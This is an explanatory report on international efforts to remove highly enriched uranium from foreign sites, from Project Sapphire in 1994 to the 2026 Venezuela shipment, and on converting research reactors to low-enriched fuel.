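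### Out by air

The planes were due back on November 16, but bad weather, mechanical faults and out-of-date forecasts delayed them for three days. The plan had called for five C-5s, but only three had reached the staging base in Turkey, and the duty officers did not know what had happened to the other two.

One plane got through on November 19. Kazakh security forces escorted the first trucks 18 miles to the airport in the dark, over black ice, and Weber worried that one would slide into the Irtysh River. At the airfield, a truck-mounted jet engine blew the ice off the runway. The first C-5 left on November 20 with half the uranium. Two more landed that day and left on November 21 with the team, its equipment and the rest of the uranium.

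The planes refueled in the air so they could fly nonstop to Dover Air Force Base in Delaware, which took about 20 hours. Armed convoys then drove the drums to Oak Ridge, where the last drums arrived on the morning of November 23, a few hours before Perry announced the operation. Some accounts date the removal to November 18, the planned departure date.

### 581 kilograms, or about 600

The weight of the uranium is less certain than the dates. Mette's note listed 600 kilograms, and officials have used that round number ever since, but not always to mean the same thing.

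| Figure | What it is said to measure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2,200 kg | everything the team repacked, including beryllium and graphite | *Project Sapphire After Action Report* |
| about 600 kg | uranium-235 | *Project Sapphire After Action Report* |
| about 600 kg | HEU | US Department of Defense |
| 581 kg | HEU | Nuclear Threat Initiative |
| 558 kg | uranium-235 | Laumulin |

At the enrichment that Gift measured, 600 kilograms of HEU would contain about 538 kilograms of uranium-235, so the after-action report and the Pentagon cannot both be right. The writer of the report most likely wrote "uranium-235" to mean all of the HEU. If so, the figures are compatible, because 600 is 581 rounded.

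Laumulin's figure of 558 kilograms of uranium-235 fits less well, because it implies about 623 kilograms of HEU. That total would agree with William Potter, an American nonproliferation scholar, who wrote in Transitions Online's *The Changing Nuclear Threat* that the team removed more than the plant had declared. The figures support only a range of about 580 to 625 kilograms for the HEU held at Ulba. The difference does not mean that any uranium went missing, but it is larger than the 25 kilograms that officials treat as enough for a bomb.

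There was also an argument about quality. Kazakh experts said only about 5 percent of the HEU was pure enough for weapons. They meant chemical purity, since every sample Gift tested was enriched to about 90 percent. Some of the alloy and powder he tested was less than a tenth uranium by weight, and the rest was mostly beryllium and other material that a bomb-maker would have had to remove. Doing so is difficult and dangerous, but much easier than enriching uranium. Starr said about 200 kilograms was nearly pure metal that needed almost no processing.

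### Was Iran after it?

According to many accounts of Sapphire, Iran was trying to get the uranium. The usual evidence is a set of crates or canisters at Ulba with Tehran addresses, but descriptions of them differ. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile describes empty canisters in the room next to the uranium. According to the Manassas newspaper, Weber and Gift saw crates labeled for Iran, and plant workers told the Americans that they held no weapons-grade uranium. Nobody confirmed what the crates did contain, and the shipper disappeared when questions arose about the paperwork. RFE/RL reports that the crates held beryllium that had never been sent.

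Officials gave inconsistent accounts of whether anyone was seeking the uranium. Starr said some information suggested that Iran knew about the Ulba plant. When Perry was asked on November 23 whether any country or terrorist group had targeted the uranium, he said, "We do not know of such targeting." Later that day an unnamed senior official said that people were shopping for this kind of material in the former Soviet Union. Another would say only that the suspect countries were near Kazakhstan, according to The Moscow Times' *How US Tackled Uranium Transfer*. Time's reporter had heard that Iran bought some low-grade uranium from the plant in 1992.

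Secretary of State Warren Christopher made the strongest claim. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Pressuring Moscow on Iranian Nuclear Sale*, he said in 1995 that Iran had tried to acquire weapons-grade plutonium from Kazakhstan and that American intervention had stopped it. But the material at Ulba was uranium, and Christopher was then trying to persuade Russia to cancel a sale of nuclear technology to Iran, so he had a reason to make the story sound as alarming as possible.

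The declassified papers do not support him. Neither Gift's analysis nor the after-action report mentions Iran, although the report was secret and its writer willingly included embarrassing details. Iran may well have wanted Ulba's beryllium, which can also be used in a warhead, but no public document shows that it tried to buy the HEU. The case for removal did not depend on Iran's interest, because the uranium would have been just as useful to any other buyer. In 2026 Kazakhstan offered to store Iran's own enriched uranium at Ulba.

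### What became of the uranium

The HEU was at Y-12 only temporarily, because Clinton's order required the Department of Energy to have it diluted into fuel for commercial power reactors. The United States Enrichment Corporation, which sold reactor fuel on the department's behalf, hired Babcock & Wilcox, which makes fuel for the US Navy, to dilute the uranium. The corporation planned to sell the resulting LEU in mid-1997, and the proceeds were to go to the US Treasury.

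Babcock & Wilcox reported that about 90 percent of the material it received was uranium mixed with beryllium and a binding agent, and the rest was oxide or metal. If that percentage applies to the full 2,200 kilograms, the oxide and metal weighed about 220 kilograms, close to Starr's estimate of the purest part.

### Tbilisi, 1998: nowhere to send it

Georgia had a much smaller problem. A Soviet-built research reactor outside Tbilisi had closed around the end of the Soviet period, leaving about 4 kilograms of fresh HEU and a little under 1 kilogram of spent fuel. Together they amounted to about a fifth of the IAEA's significant quantity. But Georgia had been through a civil war, and the institute that owned the reactor could barely pay its guards. The Georgians were willing to give the fuel up.

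The United States improved security at the site and looked for a country that would take the uranium. Russia was the natural choice because it had supplied the fuel, but talks with Moscow dragged on without result. Bringing the uranium to Tennessee, as the United States had done with the uranium from Ulba, was harder because of the spent fuel. In 1994, O'Leary had been able to assure people in Oak Ridge that the Kazakh shipment was not nuclear waste. She could not have said that about spent fuel, and a new environmental review could have taken a long time.

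Britain eventually agreed to take both kinds of fuel. In April 1998 an American military transport plane flew it to Scotland, where it went to the Dounreay nuclear site on the north coast. The operation, called Auburn Endeavor, took years to arrange even though the amount of uranium was small. Moving a small quantity saves money on packing and flights, but the receiving government has to win much the same political argument at home for 5 kilograms as for 600.

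### Vinca, 2002: a charity pays the difference

The Vinca Institute of Nuclear Sciences, near Belgrade in Serbia, had about 48 kilograms of fresh HEU, enriched to 80 percent. The Soviet Union had supplied it for a reactor that had not run since 1984. The fuel contained about 38 kilograms of uranium-235, more than the IAEA's significant quantity, and the pieces were small enough to carry by hand.

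By 2002 Russia was willing to take its fuel back from the Vinca institute, and the State Department had money to move it. But Vinca also had a large quantity of old spent fuel in a decaying storage pool, which the Serbs considered the more serious danger because it threatened their own health. They did not want to hand over the fresh fuel, which Washington wanted removed, and be left alone with the spent fuel. American nonproliferation money could pay to remove weapons-usable uranium but not for environmental cleanup, and the rules classed dealing with the spent fuel as cleanup.

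The Nuclear Threat Initiative, then a year-old nonprofit, promised $5 million to help deal with the spent fuel at Vinca, and Serbia accepted. In August 2002 more than a thousand soldiers and police guarded the route as a convoy took the fresh fuel to Belgrade airport. A plane flew it to Dimitrovgrad, a Russian nuclear research center, for down-blending. The US government paid a few million dollars. The spent fuel stayed at Vinca until 2010.

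The private contribution was small by government standards, but it mattered because a foundation can spend on whatever its board approves, and no official in Washington had the authority to offer Serbia what it was asking for.

### What the removals had in common, and what was made up each time

None of the three holders was using the uranium. Ulba's was left over from a canceled submarine project, and the reactors in Georgia and Serbia had shut down years before. Removal therefore didn't interrupt any experiments or close a working facility, which made agreement far easier than it would be at a reactor still in operation. All three governments were also poor and looking for better relations with the West.

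Nearly all of the uranium was fresh, so crews could handle it without the heavy shielded casks that spent fuel needs. Where there was spent fuel, as in Georgia and Serbia, it caused most of the trouble. In each case, negotiations lasted a year or more, and the physical work then took days or weeks.

The early removals relied mostly on improvised arrangements. Uranium from the Ulba plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk went to the United States, Tbilisi's to Britain and Vinca's to Russia, which took the Serbian fuel after showing little interest in the Kazakh and Georgian material. Pentagon lawyers had to stretch a program meant for dismantling weapons to cover the Ulba removal, and at Vinca a charity filled the funding gap. With no standard price for the material, Kazakhstan accepted computers, vehicles and an undisclosed sum, and Serbia accepted help with its spent fuel.

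In 1994 Perry told reporters that the United States was not looking to repeat Sapphire but would probably do the same in an identical situation. A standing program to return Soviet-supplied reactor fuel took shape only around the time of the Vinca flight.

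## How repatriation became a routine program

GTRI began on May 26, 2004, and ran two arrangements for returning reactor fuel to the country that supplied it. Under the first, the United States had accepted spent fuel containing American uranium since 1996. The second covered fuel of Soviet or Russian origin, under an agreement the United States and Russia signed the day after GTRI began. GTRI also added a category for material that neither arrangement covered, which officials called "gap" material.

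### Three routes, sorted by origin

The American program covers fuel whose uranium the United States enriched, as well as targets, the pieces of uranium that reactors irradiate to make medical isotopes. According to the Department of Energy's *Foreign Research Reactor Spent Nuclear Fuel* (1996), an operator whose reactor could run on LEU had to commit formally to converting it before the United States would take any of its fuel. The department would not normally accept LEU from a reactor that still had HEU to ship. It also excluded reactors that started up after the policy began, presumably so that nobody would build one expecting the United States to take the waste.

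The government has extended the offer's end date more than once. Operators originally had until 2006 to use eligible fuel and until 2009 to ship it, and in 2004 the government added ten years to both dates. NNSA's *Supplement Analysis for the Foreign Research Reactor Spent Nuclear Fuel Acceptance Program* (2019) proposed taking fuel until May 2029, but only in exceptional cases, such as when a reactor had closed or converted. Planners in 1996 had expected about 19 metric tons of uranium, but in 2019 NNSA expected the total to reach about 7 metric tons by 2029.

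The Russian route took longer to arrange. American, Russian and IAEA officials began discussing it in December 1999 and identified more than 20 reactors with Soviet or Russian fuel in 17 countries. Under the May 2004 agreement, the United States and other donors would help these countries ship their fuel to Russia, and the countries would convert their reactors once suitable LEU fuel was available. NNSA's *United States and Russian Federation Cooperate* (2004) reported that Romania, Bulgaria and Libya had each already returned 14 to 17 kilograms of fresh HEU.

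Returning spent fuel had to wait for a change in Russian law. According to a chapter in a National Academies book, a 1995 government order on importing spent fuel did not apply to fuel from research reactors, and many operators could not have paid for a shipment anyway. The chapter predicts no technical difficulty in reprocessing the fuel at Mayak, a plant in the Urals.

Some Russians doubted that the agreement would achieve much. The environmentalist Alexei Yablokov called it "largely a political rather than a practical step", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. and Russia Sign Agreement to Counter Nuclear Threat*. He argued that the two countries had exported thousands of tons of uranium and that nobody could trace much of it. But most exported uranium was LEU for power plants, and the agreement dealt with a far smaller amount of HEU at reactors known to both governments.

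The gap route covers the remaining material. NNSA's *Supplement Analysis for the U.S. Disposition of Gap Material Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2009) proposed accepting up to one metric ton of spent fuel whose HEU came from suppliers other than the United States, or came from the United States but was not covered by the 1996 environmental review. The fuel had to pose a threat to national security, be usable in an improvised nuclear bomb and be at high risk from terrorists. There also had to be no other reasonable way to secure it, such as returning it to the supplier.

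NNSA had found such fuel in 13 countries, including Iran, Syria, Pakistan and Venezuela. Canada had by far the most, enough for an estimated 41 shipping casks. A country could be counted without its government having agreed to give anything up. Ghana and Nigeria later sent their HEU to China, which had supplied it.

### Why origin decided who could take the fuel

Governments came to sort material by origin partly because they had written origin into their own rules. The American environmental review, the list of eligible countries and the fees all applied to uranium that the United States had enriched, so officials could accept shipments of it without starting a new political argument. By contrast, when the United States took Kazakhstan's uranium in 1994, it had to improvise the legal basis.

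Returning uranium to its supplier also had practical advantages. The supplier has export records of roughly what it sent, and its plants can usually process fuel of its own design. It is also easier for a government to tell voters that it is taking back its own uranium than that it is importing another country's.

Where uranium was enriched doesn't affect how easily someone could steal it. Venezuela's only research reactor, the RV-1 near Caracas, had fuel from the United States and Britain. The United States took back 54 American-supplied assemblies in October 1998 and two more in November 1999, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *HEU removed from Venezuela* (2026). The British-supplied fuel stayed in Venezuela until 2026.

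### Who paid

The Department of Energy split the costs according to the income of the country holding the fuel. For most countries it paid for everything, including preparing the fuel at the reactor. Operators in high-income countries paid for their own preparation and shipping, plus a fee for receiving, storing and eventually disposing of the fuel. The fee was based on the fuel's total weight, including its aluminum and metal casing, so operators paid for a lot of material besides uranium.

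The maximum fees did not change for sixteen years, although the department's costs rose sharply. NNSA's *Revised Fee Policy for Acceptance of Foreign Research Reactor Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2012) then doubled them in stages. For aluminum-based fuel, the most common type, the rates were:

| In force from | Fee per kg, LEU fuel | Fee per kg, HEU fuel |
|---|---|---|
| May 1996 | up to $3,750 | up to $4,500 |
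| January 2012 | $5,625 | $4,500 |
| January 2014 | $7,500 | $6,750 |
| January 2016 | $7,500 | $9,000 |

For four years, then, rich countries paid less per kilogram to return HEU than LEU. This gave operators a small reason to ship the more dangerous fuel promptly, though NNSA did not say that it intended this. The 2012 notice also set a minimum of $200,000 per shipment. At the 2016 HEU rate, the minimum applies to any shipment lighter than about 22 kilograms, which makes small stocks expensive for a wealthy holder to return. Even after the increase, American taxpayers paid part of the cost.

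### The deadlines of 2005 and 2010

GTRI's early deadlines for the Russian route were the end of 2005 for returning all fresh HEU to Russia and the end of 2010 for all spent HEU. *Cleaning House* (Baine, 2005), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, cited a forecast by the researcher Philipp Bleek that GTRI would miss the 2005 deadline and might miss the 2010 one.

Only a little over a quarter of the fresh HEU returned by October 2008 had left on time, based on a sum of the published figures. By October 2005, eight operations, including the one at Vinca, had returned 122 kilograms, and no more fresh fuel moved that year. According to NNSA, five more shipments followed in 2006 and 2007, from Libya, Poland, Germany and Vietnam. One of these, from Rossendorf in the former East Germany, contained 268 kilograms, more than all the program's earlier shipments combined.

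Bleek had complained that officials were concentrating on easy sites and leaving the hard ones for later. The Rossendorf shipment partly supports his complaint, since it moved by far the largest stock and came a year after the deadline.

Spent fuel was even slower to return. None had moved when Baine wrote, and he reported that American and IAEA officials saw Russia as a major obstacle. The first four shipments took 63 kilograms of HEU from Uzbekistan between January and April 2006. By October 2008 the total was 318 kilograms from five countries, almost half of it from Hungary.

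Whether the 2010 deadline was met depends on the version used. Presidents Bush and Putin agreed on a schedule in Bratislava in February 2005. According to EU Reporter, a Brussels news outlet, the schedule covered only spent fuel already outside reactor cores at that time, and Russia met it in full. GTRI's original goal did not exclude fuel still in reactors. That fuel had to be used, cooled and packed before it could travel, and the reactor usually had to switch to LEU first.

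By the wider standard, the program ran years late. In January 2015, 50 kilograms of HEU in Kazakhstan were still waiting to go to Russia, according to *Fuel returns* (2015), a newsletter article from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. Uzbekistan's last HEU left that year, according to a later issue (Rosatom, 2015). Poland's last 61 kilograms left in September 2016, two years after its Maria reactor converted.

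### Returns to Russia since 2022

Cooperation was already failing when the Polish fuel left. Physics World's *US unfazed by Russia ending reactor co-operation* reports that Moscow ended joint work on converting Russian reactors soon afterward. The Russian government said that converting reactors was "not an end in itself" and that HEU was still the best choice for some purposes, including making medical isotopes. Although Russia had been taking HEU back, it had also changed its rules in 2014 to let bodies other than the state own the material, which made it easier for Rosatom to export HEU fuel, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019).

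Returns to Russia appear to have stopped. Neither government seems to have announced one since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The loss is smaller than it would have been ten years earlier, because most of the countries on the 2004 list had already given up their HEU.

A country that still has Soviet-supplied fuel can dilute it at home or send it to the United States, whose rules for gap material allow HEU from other suppliers. By 2015 Kazakhstan had diluted about 30 kilograms of its own uranium from fresh reactor fuel at Ulba, the plant that Project Sapphire had emptied of HEU two decades earlier.

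### One shipment, step by step

Venezuela's RV-1 reactor shows how a removal works once the routes exist. It was built in the 1960s with help from Atoms for Peace and shut down in 1991. After the American returns of the 1990s, the site still had 20 British-supplied assemblies, two American fuel plates and six small samples, which together contained 13.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to just above 20 percent.

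At that enrichment, the fuel contained about 2.7 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly a ninth of the IAEA's significant quantity and far too little for a bomb by itself. But it had been cooling for 35 years, so its radiation had probably become a much weaker barrier to thieves.

NNSA had put Venezuela on its gap list in 2009, with an estimated three casks of fuel, but poor relations between the two governments prevented much progress. Relations changed after American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, discussed the fuel with Venezuelan officials on a visit in February, and the two governments then brought in Britain and the IAEA. The Aviationist's *Highly Enriched Uranium Removed from Venezuela* (2026) also attributes the plan to the gradual return of normal relations. Few removals begin this way, and Venezuela's consent is a poor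 guide to how other holders would respond.

**Inventory.** In March a team from the contractor that runs the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina, went to see the fuel. It needed to find out "what equipment we had, what we would need, and whether everything would fit", one of its managers said in Savannah River Site's *SRS Supports NNSA in Landmark Venezuelan Fuel Receipt Mission*. The team also worked out what regulators in each country would require. Besides the quantity of uranium, an inventory at this stage has to record the size, design and condition of each piece, because these determine which cask can carry the piece and whether the receiving site can store it.

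In 1996, the Department of Energy did most of the environmental assessment that American law requires for the whole program in a single study, which estimated the effects of shipping about 22,700 pieces of fuel from 41 countries. When the program changes, NNSA checks whether the change falls within those estimates. The 2009 gap study, which included Venezuela, found that it did. For Project Sapphire, officials had to produce a new assessment.

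Spent fuel travels in Type B packages, heavily shielded casks that must meet both the IAEA's transport standards and American rules. The radiation limit is 10 millirem per hour at two meters from the package. Inspectors measured an average of about 1 millirem per hour from 2004 to July 2017. The shipper also needs documents on security, safety and the contents of each cask, which regulators in both countries must accept.

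Operators normally do any cutting, cleaning or sealing before the fuel leaves, so that it arrives in a form the American site can store. In Venezuela, staff from the reactor's institute and the American team loaded the fuel into a cask and measured the radiation around it. According to NNSA (2026), they removed the uranium from the reactor less than six weeks after the first site visit.

The cask went 100 miles by road to a Venezuelan port, where a ship from Britain's Nuclear Transport Solutions was waiting. Specialized ships usually carry spent fuel across the ocean, and a single ship may bring up to 16 casks to the United States, often from more than one country. Distance affects cost and planning. NNSA estimates that a voyage from Japan takes about 33 days through the Panama Canal or 53 days around Africa.

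The ship reached the United States in early May. Inspectors checked the cask at Charleston, where the program uses a military port, and trucks took it to Savannah River. The United States normally takes ownership of the fuel when it comes off the ship, but since 2008 it has also been able to do so abroad.

Savannah River takes spent fuel that is aluminum-based, as Venezuela's was, while Idaho takes a type known as TRIGA.

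Venezuela's fuel is now in storage at Savannah River's L Area. Technicians are due to dissolve it at the site's H-Canyon plant, separate the uranium and dilute it to just under 20 percent enrichment. Processing has often been the slowest stage. In 2000 the Department of Energy decided to melt, dilute and bury much of its aluminum-based fuel, but it never carried out the plan and was still reviewing the alternatives in 2009. Uranium may therefore remain weapons-usable at the new site for decades, even though shipping it ends the danger at the original site within months.

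NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, said that the team had finished in months what would normally take years. That is true of the physical work, but Venezuela had already been on the list for 17 years. The speed depended on casks, ships, storage and an environmental review that the program had put in place since 1996. Some of this capacity had lapsed, so Savannah River had to restart maintenance and retrain operators before it could receive the cask.

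### Uranium that someone wants

NNSA announced the Venezuelan removal on May 8, 2026. The day before, it had announced a much larger shipment from Japan, 1.7 metric tons of high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) rather than HEU. HALEU contains between 5 and 20 percent uranium-235, and many new reactor designs need it.

The United States is short of HALEU. It has no domestic commercial source, according to The Vanguard USA's *Centrus ships first new centrifuge from Oak Ridge to Ohio* (2026). A plant in Piketon, Ohio, has made HALEU for the Department of Energy since 2023, but its new enrichment capacity is not due until 2029. In the meantime, the department is allocating what it has. World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026) reports that the latest recipients are NASA, for a nuclear-powered mission to Mars, and a company building a small reactor for the US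 Air Force.

The Japanese uranium came from the Fast Critical Assembly, a research reactor that Japan has closed. Japan promised in 2014 to send the reactor's HEU and plutonium to the United States and finished doing so in 2016, so the most dangerous material had been gone for ten years by the time of this shipment. NNSA's *U.S. Secures Largest-Ever HALEU Shipment to Power American Nuclear Industry* (2026) called the shipment a step against proliferation but dealt mostly with reactor fuel and American energy. NNSA's *45 kilograms of highly enriched uranium safely removed from Japan* (2022) had presented an earlier removal, from Kyoto University, as the fulfillment of a promise on nuclear security.

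The 2026 shipment still had some security value. Depending on its enrichment, 1.7 metric tons of HALEU contains between 85 and 340 kilograms of uranium-235, more than the IAEA's significant quantity for LEU. But only a state could enrich it further, and GTRI was created because of the threat from terrorists. Fuel supply therefore better explains why this shipment was such a priority.

The need for fuel doesn't explain the removal of uranium from Venezuela. Diluting 13.5 kilograms of uranium from just above 20 percent enrichment to just below it produces hardly more than 13.5 kilograms, less than a hundredth of the Japanese shipment. The Department of Energy would not send a ship and a team of specialists across the Caribbean for so little fuel. Security was a better reason, though the quantity was small for that too. NNSA's announcement emphasized what the removal showed about a "restored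 and renewed Venezuela", so diplomacy was probably part of the motive.

Reusing the uranium isn't new. The United States arranged to sell Kazakhstan's as power reactor fuel in the 1990s, and Russia did the same with Romania's. In those cases, turning it into fuel was a way to dispose of HEU that the donor wanted to secure. If the donor now wants the uranium for its own use, it has a reason to favor stocks that are large, clean and already enriched to below 20 percent, which are the least useful to a thief. NNSA's policy for exceptions, which its administrator signed in December 2016, works against that preference because it considers how pure and how vulnerable the material is.

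### The risk that travels with the uranium

Removal exposes the material during transport. For spent fuel, the main concern is an accident or attack that releases radiation, and NNSA estimated the risk of both in its 2009 gap study. It put the risk of one additional cancer death from a collision and fire in Charleston's port at about 2 in 10 billion. The estimate is so low because NNSA multiplied the harm from an accident by its very small probability.

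NNSA assumed that an attack would succeed, without estimating its probability, and calculated that it would cause about 16 eventual cancer deaths at Charleston. It also cited an earlier study of attacks on larger power reactor fuel, which estimated 28 deaths if the target was a truck in a city and 19 if it was a train. These consequences are serious but far smaller than those of a nuclear explosion.

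Neither estimate covers theft. A spent fuel cask weighs many tons and is hard to steal or open. Fresh HEU is easier to carry away, which is why Serbia guarded the Vinca convoy so heavily. No theft of HEU from one of these shipments is publicly known. The material also spends little time on the road compared with the decades it might otherwise spend in a poorly guarded building.

### How safe the receiving sites are

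The case for removal depends on the destination being better protected than the origin. Y-12, which receives fresh HEU from abroad, is the main American store of weapons-grade uranium and should be among the best-guarded places in the country. In the early hours of July 28, 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences and walked up to the building that holds the HEU. They painted slogans on the wall, splashed it with blood and hammered at the concrete.

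The intruders never got inside the building, which was only about two years old and would have been very hard to enter, but the guards performed badly. The Department of Energy's inspector general found that cameras had been out of order for months, that false alarms were common, and that guards who heard the hammering took it for maintenance work. In 2009, GAO had found similar problems at foreign reactors, where new equipment depended on people who did not always follow procedures. Y-12 had far more money and many more guards than those reactors, but these had not prevented the failures.

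The break-in at Y-12 is a weak argument against removal. The site already held hundreds of tons of HEU, so a few more kilograms from a foreign reactor hardly made it a more attractive target, and it needed the same level of security either way. Each removal also eliminated a target elsewhere. But a serious failure at Y-12 would put more material at risk than a failure at any of the reactors that sent HEU there.

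Savannah River has had problems with safety rather than theft. In October 2026, the site declared an emergency after a laboratory fire, which was put out (Hallas, 2026, *Emergency declared at South Carolina nuclear site after lab fire*).

Security at the Russian sites is harder to judge. Fresh fuel went mainly to Dimitrovgrad for down-blending, and spent fuel went to Mayak. The United States had paid for security upgrades across the Russian nuclear complex and could at first see some of the results. Moscow ended most of that cooperation at the end of 2014, and since then American officials have had little way to check how well Russia guards the uranium the United States paid to send there.

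## Converting reactors so that the uranium is no longer needed

Kazakhstan, Georgia and Serbia could give up their HEU because they had stopped using it, but the operator of a working reactor still needs fuel. A reactor needs a minimum amount of uranium-235 to start a chain reaction, and more to keep it going between refuelings. If a donor takes the fuel without replacing it, the reactor stops. If the donor takes only the used fuel, the operator orders more HEU, which builds up at the site again. Conversion gives the operator an LEU fuel that does the same job, so the site needs no new HEU and the removal becomes permanent.

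The United States began its conversion program, Reduced Enrichment for Research and Test Reactors, in 1978. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the program started with foreign reactors of more than one megawatt that ran on American HEU, because their cores contained several kilograms of it and needed regular refueling. In the 1980s it added American university reactors and the production of medical isotopes. The Soviet Union began a similar effort, which lowered the enrichment of much of its exported fuel from about 80 percent to 36 percent, still HEU, before money ran short in the 1980s.

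Congress added pressure in 1992 with the Schumer Amendment, which barred HEU exports to foreign reactors unless their operators promised to convert as soon as they could. The United States later asked for a similar promise before it would take back spent fuel. An operator that refused to convert could lose both its fuel supplier and its easiest way to get rid of the waste.

### What a conversion involves

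The National Academies divide a conversion into nine steps, from the first negotiations through a feasibility study, safety analysis and licensing to buying and loading the new fuel. Together, the steps generally take less than nine years if a suitable fuel already exists. The fuel must have passed irradiation tests and be commercially available. In the particular reactor, it must also last about as long as the HEU fuel, meet the safety limits, and not significantly harm performance or raise costs.

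Many operators replace only a few fuel assemblies at a time, so a core can contain both HEU and LEU for years. The US conversion office nevertheless counts a reactor as converted when the first LEU assembly goes in. The University of Michigan's reactor, the program's demonstration project, reached that point in 1981. Its core took three years to change over completely, and its spent HEU stayed at the university until October 1987, so the risk of theft hardly changed for almost six years after the official conversion.

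In 2004 GAO recommended that the Department of Energy quickly remove the HEU from reactors that had converted. The department did so at Texas A&M University. In 2016 the National Academies asked the conversion office to report separately on conversions in progress, completed conversions where all the HEU had been removed, and reactors that had closed without converting.

### Fitting five times as much uranium into the same plate

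Most research reactor fuel comes as thin plates, each with a metal covering around a layer called the fuel meat, which contains the uranium. Engineers usually keep the plates and the cooling channels between them the same size, because existing safety analyses depend on both. They also keep the core the same size, because experiments and neutron beams are arranged around it. They therefore usually change the uranium density, measured in grams of uranium per cubic centimeter of fuel meat.

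A gram of uranium enriched to 93 percent contains 0.93 grams of uranium-235, while a gram enriched to 19.75 percent, just under the limit for low-enriched uranium (LEU), contains about 0.2 grams. The converted fuel therefore needs about 4.7 times as much uranium (93 ÷ 19.75) to hold the same amount of uranium-235. Fuel meat that had 1.0 gram of uranium per cubic centimeter needs about 4.7 grams after conversion.

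In practice, a converted reactor needs still more uranium. Most of the added uranium is uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons that would otherwise keep the chain reaction going. Molybdenum, an ingredient of the newest fuels, captures about ten times as many slow neutrons as aluminum does. Some operators also want to raise the reactor's power to recover lost performance, and higher power uses up uranium-235 faster. The National Academies estimate that these effects multiply the amount of uranium needed by another factor of 1.2 to 2.0, depending on the reactor.

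| Uranium in the HEU fuel meat (g/cm³) | LEU fuel with the same uranium-235 | LEU fuel with the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.8 to 4.7 |
| 1.0 | 4.7 | 5.6 to 9.4 |
| 1.5 | 7.1 | 8.5 to 14.1 |

The rows are worked examples and do not describe particular reactors.

Each type of LEU fuel has a maximum uranium density. In dispersion fuel, particles of a uranium compound sit in a matrix, usually aluminum. Manufacturers can fill only about 50 to 55 percent of the meat, the fuel-bearing core of the plate, with particles before the plates become difficult to make and more likely to fail. Uranium silicide contains roughly 11 grams of uranium per cubic centimeter, so silicide plates reach their limit at about 6 grams, and the standard version has 4.8. Particles of uranium alloyed with 7 percent molybdenum contain about 16 grams, which raises the limit to 8 or 9. Monolithic fuel has no matrix,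 only a solid foil of uranium with 10 percent molybdenum, and reaches about 15 grams.

Standard silicide is therefore dense enough for the first row of the table. In the second row, it would just cover the basic ratio of 4.7 but not the allowance, so a uranium-molybdenum fuel is needed. Only the foil is dense enough for the upper end of the third row. Engineers can sometimes get around these limits by making the meat thicker, and they are now evaluating silicide for one of the most demanding American reactors, the High Flux Isotope Reactor at Oak Ridge.

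Besides being dense enough, the fuel must survive intense heat and radiation without swelling so much that it blocks the cooling water or splits its covering. Uranium-molybdenum plates had trouble with this swelling.

### Which reactors converted, and which are left

Silicide fuel was good enough for many reactors of low or medium power, because their HEU fuel had plenty of room for more uranium and their plates did not run very hot. Operators were still slow to convert. In 2004 GAO found that only 39 of the 105 reactors on the American list had converted, and that many of the others could already have run on LEU.

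The latest official total, in the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, is 111 research reactors and isotope plants converted or confirmed as closed by the end of September 2025. NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025) uses the same number for reactors alone. An earlier NNSA total of 109 consisted of 104 reactors and five isotope plants, so the current number of reactors is probably 106. Some of these reactors closed instead of converting. According to the operator of FRM II, a German reactor, more than 70 reactors have converted worldwide, which suggests that up to a third of the Department of Energy's total consists of closures.

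Kyoto University's critical assembly, a small, very low-power reactor for testing core designs, brought the total to 111. Two of its three cores needed a new uranium-molybdenum fuel. A South Korean institute made the alloy powder and a French company turned it into fuel, in a collaboration that took a decade. The assembly stopped operating in 2021, and in December 2025 it was still waiting for the regulator's permission to restart.

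The hardest cases are the high-performance reactors, which generate a great deal of power in a small core to produce intense neutron radiation. FRM II's *Facts on research and implication of the conversion* lists eight outside Russia that still run on uranium enriched to 93 percent:

| Reactor | Country | First ran | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Test Reactor | United States | 1967 | 250 |
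| High Flux Isotope Reactor | United States | 1965 | 100 |
| BR2 | Belgium | 1961 | 100 |
| RHF | France | 1971 | 58.3 |
| FRM II | Germany | 2004 | 20 |
| NBSR (National Institute of Standards and Technology) | United States | 1967 | 20 |
| University of Missouri reactor | United States | 1966 | 10 |
| MIT reactor | United States | 1958 | 6 |

A reactor's total power does not determine whether it can convert to low-enriched uranium. A 10-megawatt Czech reactor at Řež converted in 2011, while MIT's 6-megawatt reactor has no suitable low-enriched fuel.

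Five of the eight belong to the United States, which started the conversion program. It has converted or closed every domestic reactor that could use an existing LEU fuel, but GAO noted in August 2026 that NNSA still supplies HEU for some civilian purposes, including research reactors. Russia has an even larger share of the remaining work. In 2016 it had more than 40 percent of the 74 civilian reactors that used HEU or planned to, and it had fully converted only one, Argus, before cooperation with the United States broke down. Work continues in Kazakhstan, where engineers have made trial LEU fuel for the IGR reactor, according to the National Nuclear Center of the Republic of Kazakhstan's *Advances in IGR Reactor Conversion Program* (2026).

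In 2009 the American program planned to finish by 2018. By 2016 it had added more reactors to its list, moved the date to 2035, and set 2032 for the American high-performance reactors. These appear to be the latest overall targets. They were based on the monolithic fuel qualifying for use by 2022, which it did not. In June 2026 the NRC and NNSA were still discussing how to qualify and manufacture it, according to NRC's *Closed Meeting with DOE NNSA on HEU to LEU Conversion* (2026). The 2032 date now looks very optimistic, since the operators cannot get their licenses until the fuel has qualified.

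The National Academies attributed part of the delay to management. The program had chosen its fuel without enough involvement from the companies that would make it, and by the time it settled on the foil it had no time left to explore alternatives. Belgium may convert sooner. It has tested LEU assemblies in BR2 and planned to convert the reactor fully in 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgian research reactor tests high-performance LEU fuel*.

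According to C&EN's *Civilian Reactors Lag In Conversion*, the National Academies also proposed that reactors using weapons-grade uranium switch to fuel enriched to 45 percent or less while they wait for LEU. This fuel would need to hold only about twice as much uranium in the same space, and a thief would have to steal about twice as much of that uranium to make a bomb. But the fuel would still be HEU, and operators would have to go through licensing twice.

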